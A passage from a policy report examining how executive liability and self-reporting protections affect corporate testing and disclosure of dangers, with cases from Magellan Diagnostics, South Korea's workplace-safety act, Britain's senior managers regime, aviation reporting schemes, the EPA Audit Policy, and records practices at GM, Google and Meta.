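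Around June 2013, while Magellan was seeking FDA clearance for a newer device, LeadCare Ultra, its executives allegedly learned that a fault could make the device's results falsely low. They released it that December without telling the FDA or customers. When customers found the fault themselves, Magellan told them it had only recently identified the problem. Magellan's 2013 tests had pointed to the same fault in LeadCare II, which earned the company far more than any other product. The chief executive, Amy Winslow, was preparing to sell the company. Prosecutors alleged that she told an employee to stop studying the fault in LeadCare II because Magellan needed to maintain "plausible deniability".

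Magellan reported the Ultra fault only after an outside consultant threatened to tell the FDA himself if the company didn't. It told the FDA about LeadCare II only after the company was sold for $66 million in March 2016. The FDA later asked when Magellan had discovered the problem, and the company gave it a timeline that left out the 2013 studies.

Johnson's *United States v. Winslow* reports that Magellan Diagnostics pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay a $28.1 million fine, forfeit $10.9 million and pay $9.3 million to compensate patients. In March 2025 Winslow and the chief operating officer, Hossein Maleknia, pleaded guilty to felonies involving misbranded devices, and the head of quality and regulatory affairs, Reba Daoust, pleaded guilty to making false statements. The more serious fraud charges, which carried up to 20 years, did not lead to convictions, and none of the three went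 to prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements* reports that in October and November 2025 the judge sentenced Winslow to a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine, Maleknia to nine months of home detention and a $20,000 fine, and Daoust to a year of probation, half of it in home detention, and a $600 fine.

According to the indictment, Winslow received a bonus of about $2 million after the sale. Her fine was half of one percent of that. She also lost a year of freedom, has a felony record, and presumably had large legal bills, but the fine alone would do little to deter an executive weighing a sale against a recall.

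Johnson, a former FDA enforcement lawyer, presents the case as a continuation of *Park*. It differs from *Park* in that the original misbranding charges alleged an intent to defraud and mislead, which prosecutors don't have to prove for a *Park* misdemeanour. The case is therefore better evidence of how the law treats executives who know about a violation than of how it treats those who don't.

The order to stop studying the fault, if Winslow gave it, is the clearest example in these cases of an executive choosing not to investigate. But the prosecutors tied it to the sale of the company, not to fear of personal liability. A buyer would have paid less for a company whose best product might be faulty, even if no executive could ever go to prison.

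### Describing a trial and answering a regulator

Two other prosecutions concerned what people said about existing evidence. W. Scott Harkonen was chief executive of InterMune, which tested one of its drugs on 330 people with a fatal lung disease. The trial missed its main goal. Company analysts then looked at subgroups and found that, among patients with mild to moderate disease, far fewer of those on the drug had died. In 2002 Harkonen issued a press release saying the trial had demonstrated a survival benefit. A larger trial later found no such benefit.

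A jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud in 2009 and acquitted him of felony misbranding. He received probation, six months of home confinement and a $20,000 fine. His appeals failed, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Harkonen hadn't hidden a test or invented numbers, and his supporters feared that the case would make scientists afraid to interpret their results in public. The opposing view is that a company can mislead people with accurate numbers, and that the law has to cover this to keep evidence honest. His liability depended on what he knew and intended, so the case can't show how liability based on position works.

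Lauren Stevens, a lawyer at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, was responsible for answering an FDA inquiry into whether the company had promoted an antidepressant for weight loss. Prosecutors charged her with obstruction and false statements, partly because she had not handed over slides that some of the company's paid speakers had used. In 2011 the judge acquitted her before the defence presented its case, finding that she had relied in good faith on the advice of outside lawyers.

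Harkonen was convicted after volunteering a bold claim, while Stevens, who gave a guarded answer with lawyers' help, was acquitted. An executive who heard about both cases might well decide to say less about her evidence and to consult lawyers first, though two cases with very different facts can't establish a rule.

### How knowledge gets back in

The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021) lists what its staff should consider before recommending a misdemeanour case against an executive. They start with her position and whether she had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. She need not have known about the violation or taken part in it, but her knowledge and participation "may be relevant". Staff also consider whether the violation was serious, widespread, obvious or harmful, whether the company ignored earlier warnings, and how good the evidence is.

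Some of these criteria favour an executive who avoided finding out about a danger. If her company ran no tests, it received fewer warnings that she could ignore, and its files hold less evidence. Other criteria work against her, since an obvious violation undermines a claim not to have noticed it, and harm to the public counts whatever she knew. The criteria don't bind the FDA, and the Justice Department makes the final decision, so their effect on real cases is uncertain.

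The sentences don't show a simple reward for ignorance either:

| Case | What the executives had been told | Conviction | Penalty for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dotterweich* | Nothing, as far as anyone proved | Misdemeanour | $1,500 and 60 days' probation |
| *Park* | FDA warnings about two warehouses | Misdemeanour | $250 |
| Purdue | Disputed; they admitted only responsibility | Misdemeanour | $34.5 million in total, probation, exclusion |
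| Synthes | The judge found personal participation by at least one | Misdemeanour | 5 to 9 months in prison, $100,000 each |
| Quality Egg | Positive barn tests, but not that the eggs were contaminated | Misdemeanour | 3 months in prison, $100,000 each |
| Acclarent | How the company sold its device | Misdemeanour | $1 million and $500,000 |
| Magellan | Tests showing the fault | Felony | Home detention or probation, up to $20,000 |

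Dotterweich, the defendant with the least knowledge, received a light sentence. But the DeCosters went to prison and the Magellan executives did not, although the evidence in the Magellan case was the most explicit. Differences in harm may explain some of this. Investigators traced thousands of illnesses to the DeCosters' eggs, and three patients died in the Synthes operations, whereas the effect of a falsely low lead reading from Magellan's tests on any one child is hard to determine. Sentencing also varies between judges and decades, and seven cases are too few to separate these causes.

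In the worked example, harsher penalties couldn't persuade the executive to test if knowing of the danger multiplied them by four or more. Here the maximum prison term is three years with intent and one year without. If prosecutors were also twice as likely to charge an executive who knew, her expected prison term would be six times as long as if she hadn't known. The threshold of four depends on the example's invented numbers, but whatever the threshold, a law that sets nearly equal penalties for knowing and not knowing can still leave a large gap in expected penalties, because prosecutors can choose the cases with the best documentary evidence that the executive knew.

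### Tests that companies can't refuse

Executives at a US drug company can't respond to the risk of prosecution by running no tests, because the company must show the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, normally through controlled trials on patients. The company must also report serious side effects that emerge in trials and after the drug goes on sale.

This makes drug makers a poor guide to how executives behave when testing is optional. It may also explain why the drug cases above are mostly about how companies described their evidence. Purdue and InterMune had the studies, and the dispute was over what they told doctors and investors. Drug makers still have some room to avoid learning about dangers, by not studying uses that the FDA hasn't approved and not running follow-up studies that nobody has demanded.

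Rules for devices are often looser than for drugs, since a device that closely resembles one already on sale can usually reach the market without a trial on patients. Even so, the fault in LeadCare Ultra was first found during the FDA clearance process. Magellan's executives allegedly hid that result, but the 2013 studies still existed and became central to the case against them. LeadCare II was already on the market, so Winslow could allegedly just tell someone to stop testing it.

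Egg producers had the most freedom over testing until July 2010, when a federal rule began to require large farms to test their barns and, if the barns were positive, their eggs. The rule closes the gap that *DeCoster* left open, because a large farm that skips the barn test to avoid having to test its eggs now violates the rule.

Compulsory tests work only if companies run them honestly. Quality Egg claimed in its safety plan that it tested its flocks for salmonella, but it never did. For years, it also falsified food safety records and lied to auditors. Under the FDA's manual, the agency normally gives people notice and a chance to respond before it recommends prosecution, but it can skip this step if it believes the warning might lead them to alter or destroy evidence.

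### The cases that nobody brings

Most of these prosecutions depended on written evidence, such as the barn results, the 2013 lead studies and the 1970 letter to Park. Like other known cases of suppression, these prosecutions leave out most companies that never ran the study or wrote anything down, so they may exaggerate how often executives know about a danger and hide it.

*DeCoster* is a partial exception, because missing records counted against the company. A government expert reported that the barns had almost no records showing that staff had carried out the salmonella control plans. Missing records can be evidence when a company is supposed to keep them. But nobody would have looked for these records if thousands of people hadn't fallen ill from a disease that investigators could trace to particular farms.

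Prosecutors also rarely use the doctrine. Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, calls *Park* "seldom used" in *Under U.S. v. Park*. The FDA revived it around 2010, after years of dormancy according to Hogan Lovells' *Re-emergence of FDA Park Doctrine Prosecutions*. The Tan Sheet's *Misdemeanor Charges Drive FDA's Park Doctrine Enforcement* (2010) reported that the agency would push prosecutors to take more misdemeanour cases. The Synthes sentences came a year later, but an executive's chance of facing such a charge still appears small.

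Practitioners disagree about whether these cases do any good. The FDA manual says that misdemeanour cases against executives can strongly deter both the defendants and other companies. Johnson similarly explains that the government thinks a fine on the company may not be enough. He expected the Magellan case to have more impact if the executives received significant prison time, but they received none. Three authors in the medical journal JAMA have called for more such prosecutions, and the lawyers who write the FDA Law Blog disagreed in a reply. In *DeCoster*, trade associations for manufacturers and drug companies filed briefs supporting the executives.

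These opinions are about whether liability deters violations, not whether it produces evidence. A company could respond to *Park* by cleaning its warehouses, inspecting them more often, or keeping letters about them from reaching its president. All three might reduce convictions, but only the second would certainly produce more evidence of danger. To distinguish these responses, researchers would have to compare how much companies tested and reported before and after a well-known prosecution, ideally alongside similar companies whose executives had no reason to feel threatened.

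## What changed when laws exposed executives or protected reports

South Korea and Britain have passed laws that expose executives to punishment for failures that occur while they are in charge. Other laws promise to spare people or companies that report their own mistakes. Each law changed incentives on a known date, so researchers can compare what people did before and after. But other things changed at about the same time, so none of these comparisons cleanly isolates a law's effect.

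### Prison for chief executives in South Korea

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act has applied to businesses with at least 50 employees since January 2022 and to those with 5 to 49 since January 2024. It aims to prevent serious accidents by punishing owners and "responsible managing officers" whose neglect of safety duties led to casualties, according to KLRI's English text, *Serious Accidents Punishment Act*. If a worker dies, a convicted executive faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $700,000).

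The Act's detailed rules require executives to set up a way of finding hazards and to check regularly that it works. This duty is close to position-based liability, so in theory the Act should make executives look for danger.

In August 2025 the National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, published an evaluation of the Act's first three years. It found no significant fall in deaths except at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. That exception is hard to attribute to the Act, which exempted most of these workplaces for its first two years. Large companies, which had been exposed the longest and had the most money to spend on safety, showed no clear improvement.

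Other counts are no more encouraging. Jeong (2026), a lawyer, reports 623 deaths linked to breaches of safety duties in 2022, 597 in 2023 and 589 in 2024, a fall of about 5%. This series starts in the Act's first year, so it can't show whether deaths changed when the Act took effect. Land ministry figures, cited in a press report reproduced by the law firm Daeryun, put worker deaths at the 20 largest builders at 33 in 2022, 28 in 2023 and 35 in 2024, but numbers this small can easily rise or fall by chance.

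The main confounder is a slump in construction, one of the most dangerous industries. BizHankook, a Korean business news site, reports that construction starts fell by about 24% in 2023 and another 6% in 2024, and concludes that nobody can firmly credit the Act with the recent fall in construction deaths. It also reports that construction employment fell by only 0.4% and 2.3% in those years. The slump therefore explains more of the fall in deaths if danger depends on the number of new projects than if it depends on the number of workers.

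### Many cases, few prison terms

The Act may have had little effect because executives rarely go to prison under it. Of the 1,252 cases that the Research Service examined, 917 (73%) were still unresolved. Courts acquitted 10.7% of defendants, compared with 3.1% in ordinary criminal cases, and suspended 85.7% of sentences, compared with 36.5%. The average fine was 72.8 million won, or about $50,000.

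More recent sentences look similar. In March 2026 South Korea's labour ministry (2026) named 22 workplaces whose cases had ended in final convictions in the second half of 2025. One executive went to prison, 22 received suspended prison terms, and one received a suspended term and a fine. The justice minister has blamed the number of suspended sentences on a lack of sentencing guidelines, according to BizHankook's *Will the Supreme Court Establish Sentencing Guidelines*. Jeong reports that the Supreme Court's sentencing commission had started preparing guidelines by July 2026.

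The courts have been stricter about who is covered. In January 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court (2026) rejected an argument that an accident was exempt from the Act because it happened at a factory with fewer than 50 regular workers.

Critics worry that companies have responded by spending money on lawyers and paperwork instead of safety. The Research Service's figures can't settle this, because they cover deaths, cases and sentences, not company spending. The court decisions suggest that executives have reason to spend on both safety and paperwork. In a case that Daeryun describes, a judge sent a chief executive to prison for a year. The judge gave significant weight to his failure to remove hazards, but also counted his failure to set evaluation criteria against him. Removing a hazard protects workers directly, while written criteria protect them only if somebody uses them. But criteria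 cost little, and an executive can show them to a court whether or not anyone uses them.

The Act leaves room for this because it relies partly on companies to regulate themselves. In a study of the Act's effectiveness, Lee Seung-woo and Park Hyun-a (2025), of a union-affiliated institute, trace this approach to British safety law, under which managers design a safety system to suit their own workplace. A court must then judge whether the system was good enough, and documents are the easiest evidence to produce. Slow investigations also encourage spending on lawyers. More than half of the cases took longer than six months, so an executive may need legal advice long before she learns whether she will be charged.

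The Act does make some evidence public. After a final conviction, the labour ministry can publish the accident's cause and the company's record of serious accidents over the previous five years. But by then someone has already been hurt, so publication comes much too late to give the kind of warning that a safety test provides.

### Britain's named managers

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making", according to the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. The regime applied to banks from March 2016, fully to insurers from December 2018, and to most other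 financial firms a year later.

Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. When her firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can penalise her if she didn't take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. They don't have to prove that she knew about the breach. This test, from *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities* of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, resembles the negligence reading of *Park* that Judge Gruender favoured in the egg case.

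The government originally planned to have the regulator presume that a manager was responsible unless she could show that she had taken reasonable steps. It dropped this rule before the regime began and instead required the regulator to prove that she hadn't, according to Mondaq's *Individual accountability the senior managers and beyond*. A manager who has to prove her own diligence needs records of what she asked and what she learned. When the regulator has the burden of proof, having few records may help her, although she would still be taking a risk if she had no evidence of her efforts.

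The regime also requires senior managers to tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear about, and this duty has been enforced against individuals. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes how the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other main regulator, faulted a senior manager at BancTrust for failing to disclose matters that nobody else at the firm fully knew about. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a penalty against Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, over a misleading letter to the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. Few of the rules in this report punish silence as this duty does, but neither case concerned the results of a safety test.

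### What the regulators found

In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour for the better. The PRA advises caution about these answers because the respondents were answering their own regulator. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, adds that the 120 firms surveyed were less than a tenth of those the PRA regulated.

More independent evidence comes from the Banking Standards Board's annual survey of bank employees. The share who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially if things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the mix of employees surveyed changed over that period, and rules on bankers' pay that predated the new regime were also meant to make leaders more responsible. The PRA tried to separate the effects of the regime and the pay rules using data on bonuses. From 2014 to 2018, firms reported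 nearly 400 serious events that led them to cut someone's variable pay, but the PRA couldn't confirm from the data that the regime had added anything to the effect of the pay rules.

Surveys suggest that the regime changed senior people more than their staff. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* describes a study of 60 senior managers at 25 banks by the trade association UK Finance. The study found that the managers had become more cautious but saw less evidence of change at lower levels. Junior staff often notice a problem first, so greater caution among senior managers may not bring much more information to light.

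In a later consultation, 89% of those who answered agreed that the regime had made individuals easier to hold to account, and 71% that it had improved conduct and soundness, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025). Some said that outside directors now felt able to challenge executives more firmly. A minority warned that managers might focus narrowly on their own areas and on protecting themselves. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* (2022) makes the related argument that enforcement that looks rigid could lead firms to treat good culture as a box-ticking exercise.

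None of these surveys compares firms under the regime with similar firms outside it. Such a comparison would have been possible because insurers and investment firms joined years after banks did.

### Sixteen notifications

The PRA's count of disciplinary notifications bears more directly on whether firms reveal bad news. Firms must notify the regulators when they discipline somebody for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers, who as a group held roughly 7,850 positions, and 104 about less senior staff in the certification part of the regime. The PRA called the total modest.

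Senior managers may rarely have misbehaved, but firms also had reasons not to turn a complaint into a formal case. A new employer must ask for references covering the past six years, so it can learn of a misconduct finding. The PRA heard that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment, and that employees were therefore sensitive about such comments. A manager who likes a colleague may therefore prefer to speak to her privately rather than give her a written warning.

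Penalties have been rare. *Is the Senior Managers & Certification Regime 'fit for purpose'?* (Lawther, 2020) reports that the FCA opened 34 investigations under the regime from March 2016 to September 2020, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. The consultancy Bovill obtained these figures through a freedom-of-information request. By July 2025 the FCA had opened 98 investigations into suspected breaches of its conduct rules, which cover most staff, not only senior managers. Of these, 22 were still open and eight had led to fines, six of them with bans, not counting penalties that could still be appealed.

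The threat to senior managers has also fluctuated. *A View From The Exchange*, by the law firm Ashurst, reports that the FCA opened 11 investigations into them in 2023 and only one in the first ten months of 2024. The FCA then opened seven in the nine months to July 2025, three of them into chief executives. Ashurst suspects from these managers' roles that they worked at smaller firms. According to a later analysis by Stephenson Harwood, cases solely against individuals made up less than 1% of new matters in the year to March 2026. Several firms told the FCA that so few outcomes would weaken deterrence and that investigations took too long.

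Britain is now loosening the regime. The first changes mostly took effect on 24 April 2026 and cover matters such as criminal record checks, references and temporary appointments, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). The government and regulators want to halve the burden on firms. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government says it will repeal the statutory duty to report conduct breaches and let the regulators decide what firms must report. Firms had argued that the duty covered trivial matters and that they didn't know what the regulators did with the information. A bill to make the legal changes finished its committee stage in the House of Lords in July 2026.

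If notifications fall further under the new rules, the count alone will not show whether firms have stopped reporting trivia or stopped reporting serious misconduct. Managers would still have their own duty to take reasonable steps.

### Pilots who report their mistakes

Aviation regulators have tried to get more evidence by promising not to punish the people who supply it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a misunderstanding similar to the TWA crew's. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't receive the warning.

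The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the scheme, which became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before it adds a report to its database. The FAA has promised not to use these reports to punish people, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

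Reporting can also spare a pilot a penalty. If the FAA learns of her violation in another way, it normally waives the penalty as long as she sent NASA a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA hadn't found her in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. This is a form of self-disclosure credit that doesn't require telling the regulator who disclosed.

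NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received well over a million reports. NASA warns that the reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to submit them. A pilot who fears losing her licence has more reason to file a report than one who saw something equally dangerous but broke no rule.

### Denmark's before and after

Air traffic controllers in Denmark could face punishment for mistakes they reported, and in 2000 the head of their association explained on national television why they reported so few. In 2001 parliament passed a law that made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment, and made breaching a reporter's confidentiality punishable. Controllers were protected only if they reported within 72 hours, and the protection didn't cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs.

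Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, who worked for the Danish air traffic control company Naviair, described the results in *The creation of an aviation safety reporting culture in Danish air traffic control*. Naviair received 15 reports in the year before the new system, 20 in the system's first 24 hours, and 980 in its first year.

Danish airspace can't have become 65 times as dangerous in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from people reporting more. It is much less clear that protection from punishment caused all of it, because the law also made reporting a duty and Naviair campaigned to persuade controllers to use the system. Many of the extra reports may have described minor events that nobody would have thought worth reporting before. Those reports could still be useful, because the same small lapse may cause a collision elsewhere, but the count doesn't measure how many of them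 led to a repair.

Conversely, a Dutch case suggests that prosecuting staff can reduce reporting. In December 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew at Amsterdam abandoned their take-off after seeing another aircraft being towed across the runway in poor visibility. Nobody was hurt, but prosecutors charged three people from air traffic control. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker reports in *Just Culture* (2007) that Dutch controllers then filed about half as many incident reports. This is only one case, and some controllers may have stopped reporting in protest rather than from fear. Still, the penalties were very small compared with others in this report. The trial court imposed small fines, and the appeal court imposed no penalty.

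### Doctors and nurses

Health systems have borrowed aviation's protections for people who report safety problems. Denmark extended its approach to hospitals in 2004, requiring staff to report harmful events and barring employers and the authorities from punishing them for reporting. In the US, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps certain reports that hospitals send to specialist safety organisations out of court. It doesn't protect patients' original medical records, so lawyers can still use those to find out what happened.

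Prosecutions of clinicians have caused great alarm, but much of the evidence about their effects is what clinicians say they will do. In 2022 a Tennessee jury convicted the nurse RaDonda Vaught of criminally negligent homicide for giving a patient the wrong drug. She had admitted the mistake promptly, and nursing organisations warned that her conviction would lead others to keep quiet about their mistakes.

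In Britain, a jury convicted the junior doctor Hadiza Bawa-Garba of manslaughter in 2015 over the death of a six-year-old boy. Many doctors believed that prosecutors had used the private reflections she wrote for her training, and some said they would write less candidly in future. Her defence organisation said the reflections had not been part of the evidence at her trial. A government review nevertheless recommended in 2018 that the doctors' regulator lose its power to demand such notes. Like outside directors who overestimate their chance of paying damages, doctors may have changed what they wrote merely because they misjudged their legal risk.

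### Companies that report their own pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers lower penalties to companies rather than to individual workers. Its Audit Policy, introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000, covers companies that discover an environmental violation, report it within 21 days and fix it, usually within 60 days. If the company found the violation through a systematic audit and meets the other conditions, the EPA drops the part of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of the offence. If the company meets the other conditions but had no systematic audit, the EPA drops 75% of that part. It can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

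*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by the law professor Jodi Short and the management scholar Michael Toffel, examined which companies took up the offer. It found that facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action. Immunity for disclosed violations also made reporting more likely. So the promise of leniency worked best on companies that had reason to think the regulator might catch them anyway.

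Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the violations companies disclosed were typically less serious than those the EPA detected itself, and often concerned record-keeping or missing reports. Companies may have had few serious violations to disclose, or they may have used the policy to clear up paperwork while keeping quiet about worse problems, and we can't tell which from the number of disclosures.

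Short and Toffel also found, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), that companies that reported went on to improve both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these companies less often afterwards. Fewer inspections could make a company's compliance record look better without any real improvement, so the results on environmental performance are more persuasive. The main remaining confounder is that companies already trying to improve are more likely to audit themselves and report what they find.

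A third study, Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), examined facilities covered by the US Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Companies that promised to police themselves were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them closely, and were also more likely to if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Companies with a poor compliance record were less likely to keep it, which suggests that leniency alone may not reform the worst companies.

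### Accidents, reports and paperwork

These laws produce different kinds of statistics, and a rise means something different in each.

| Law | What it makes countable | What a rise could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Korean Act | Deaths at work | More danger, or more people doing dangerous jobs |
| British regime | Disciplinary cases that firms report | More misconduct, or firms less willing to overlook it |
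| Danish aviation law | Incidents that controllers report | More incidents, more candour, or a lower threshold for reporting |
| EPA Audit Policy | Violations that companies disclose | More violations, more audits, or more tidying of paperwork |

Deaths are the hardest of these to hide, so the Korean figures are a fairly good guide to harm, but they are almost no help in judging whether executives learned of hazards earlier. Reports have the opposite weakness, because people can file thousands of them without making anything safer. The most convincing evidence that a law worked would be a rise in reports followed by a fall in accidents that are impossible to hide, among people the law covers but not among similar people it doesn't. None of these cases provides all of this evidence. Fatal air accidents, for example, are too rare in a country as small as Denmark to show the effect of one law.

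The two approaches have also been tried on different people. Korea and Britain threatened executives, while the aviation schemes mainly protect pilots, controllers and other front-line staff. A controller who reports a near miss is usually describing an unintentional mistake, and her employer loses little if it becomes known. An executive who reports a danger may be describing a product she decided to sell, and the report could cost the company most of its revenue. The FAA's waiver would not cover her, since it applies only to inadvertent violations.

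The EPA's policy comes closer to a chief executive's situation, but it protects the company. The agency promises not to recommend criminal charges against a company that meets its conditions, but reserves the right to recommend them against individual managers and employees. A chief executive deciding whether to disclose therefore faces the same conflict between her company's interests and her own as she would under Arlen and Kraakman's proposal.

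## How lawyers shape internal research and records

Before a company can report a danger, somebody there has to notice it, and outsiders usually need a written record to prove it. At large companies, lawyers influence what staff write, what researchers study and who sees the results. Lawsuits and official inquiries have shown how this worked at General Motors (GM), Google and Meta. In each case mainly the company stood to pay, so these records can't show what personal liability for executives would add.

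### Words to avoid at General Motors

In some GM cars, the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the power steering and airbags. GM started recalling the cars in February 2014, more than ten years after the first went on sale. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) links the switches to 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

GM asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. CNN's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) describes what he found about a bulletin that GM sent to dealers and the regulator in December 2005. The draft said the cars could "stall", but GM's product investigators took the word out. The manager who wrote the draft explained that "stall" was a "hot" word because it might suggest that the cars needed a recall. GM had used the word in a notice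 to dealers ten months earlier.

In 2008 GM trained engineers in how to write about faults. The training slides, reproduced in the US car-safety regulator NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), list about 70 "judgment words" to avoid. Some are jokes, such as "Kevorkianesque", but the list also includes "safety", "defect" and "problem". GM told them to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

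Some of the advice was sensible. The slides contrast comments from drivers of company cars, such as "a lawsuit waiting to happen", with an exact account of how many seconds a set of wipers ran before stopping. The exact account is more useful to an engineer. GM also told staff to deal with any risk they identified. But a precise description of a fault can leave out how serious it is. The bad examples also included "Dangerous ... almost caused accident", which would help an engineer decide what to fix first.

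Valukas found that some GM staff took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. As a result, many meetings had no clear record of who attended or what they decided. No witness could name a lawyer who had told staff not to take notes, and Valukas found no document containing that instruction.

The wording rules probably didn't cause the delay by themselves. By 2005, well before the training, engineers had classed the stalling as an inconvenience to customers because they didn't realise that the switch also turned off the airbags. This meant they could reject repairs as too expensive. Avoiding the word "safety" does make a mistake like that harder for colleagues to notice.

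GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, called the findings "brutally tough" and "deeply troubling", as reported in DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. She said Valukas had found no conspiracy to cover up the facts and that 15 people had left the company. In its settlement with NHTSA, GM agreed to disavow the kind of advice in the slides. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, accused Valukas of leaving out evidence that top managers had considered stalling a safety defect, in its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014). If the group is right, honest confusion explains less of the delay.

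### Google's disappearing chats

Antitrust cases revealed how Google handled its internal records, though the evidence at issue concerned competition rather than physical danger. From 2008, Google deleted internal chats after 24 hours unless someone turned the history on. It left that choice to employees even after it had been sued and had a duty to keep evidence. Under a policy called "Communicate with Care", it also trained staff to hold sensitive conversations with the history off. For emails on some sensitive subjects, the training advised staff to add a lawyer, mark the message privileged and ask for advice. The Justice Department complained in 2022 that the lawyers often never replied, which suggests that the senders mainly wanted the emails to be privileged.

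Google answered that it taught employees about privilege as other companies did and had given the department more than four million documents. It also said there was no evidence that it had intentionally destroyed chats. In 2023 Judge James Donato, who heard a case brought by the games company Epic, found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of litigation. He let the jury assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic.

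In the government's case over internet search, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was "taken aback by the lengths" to which Google went to avoid a paper trail. He noted that the case lacked the openly anticompetitive messages that emerged in the government's earlier case against Microsoft. The training may have kept Google's staff from writing such messages, although they may also have had fewer anticompetitive ideas to record. Mehta ruled against Google anyway and saw no need to punish it separately for the chats. In a 2025 case about online advertising, Judge Leonie Brinkema also ruled against Google without punishing it separately, and she criticised its misuse of privilege.

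Google lost these cases despite the thin record because a judge can find an illegal monopoly from contracts and market shares without knowing what any manager thought. But if an executive's liability depends on what they knew, a few missing messages could be enough for them to avoid it.

### Meta's research on young users

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, made public internal studies of how Instagram affected teenagers, and Congress held hearings. Six current and former researchers later alleged that Meta responded by having lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive safety research, according to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). If they are right, the exposure of candid research led the company to produce less of it.

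Two of the researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, had studied Meta's virtual-reality products and testified to the Senate in September 2025. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office quotes exhibits from the whistleblowers, which describe topics that went unstudied, including bullying and grooming in virtual reality, and a rule against asking teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. At the hearing, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), Senator Blumenthal said that monitors from the legal department had demanded the destruction of data about adults soliciting children for sex acts.

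Meta replied that the examples were cherry-picked to fit a false story and that it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual-reality division, as reported in TechYes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*. The approvals show that Meta did not stop all such research, but the whistleblowers were complaining about the questions researchers had to leave out, which can't be identified from the number of studies approved.

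The best documents come from a lawsuit in which the District of Columbia accuses Meta of misleading consumers about the harm its products do to teenagers. Meta handed over four sets of messages between researchers, then tried to take them back by claiming they were privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams describes them in D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. Two relay advice to remove parts of a study about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. The third concerns lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The fourth is about a presentation on harmful content that researchers had planned to give Meta's executives, so the lawyers may have influenced what those executives heard.

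Williams ruled in October 2025 that Meta couldn't keep the messages secret. She relied on the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege doesn't cover advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime, a fraud or, in her reading, similar misconduct. She found probable cause that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability while it already faced related lawsuits, but she did not decide whether it had done so. Meta said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

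In January 2026, two California courts upheld the privilege for the same four documents. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), which supports Meta, describes their reasons. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider, and found that the versions of the documents from before and after the advice both still existed. The state court held that privilege covers advice about the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. In July 2026 the District's appeals court refused to overturn Williams's order, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable" error, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

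The California rulings protect existing evidence but do little when a company decides not to create any. A court can compare drafts of a study that a lawyer edited, but if the lawyer talks the company out of doing the study, there are no drafts to compare, and the state court's rule keeps the advice private.

### Audits that employers kept to themselves

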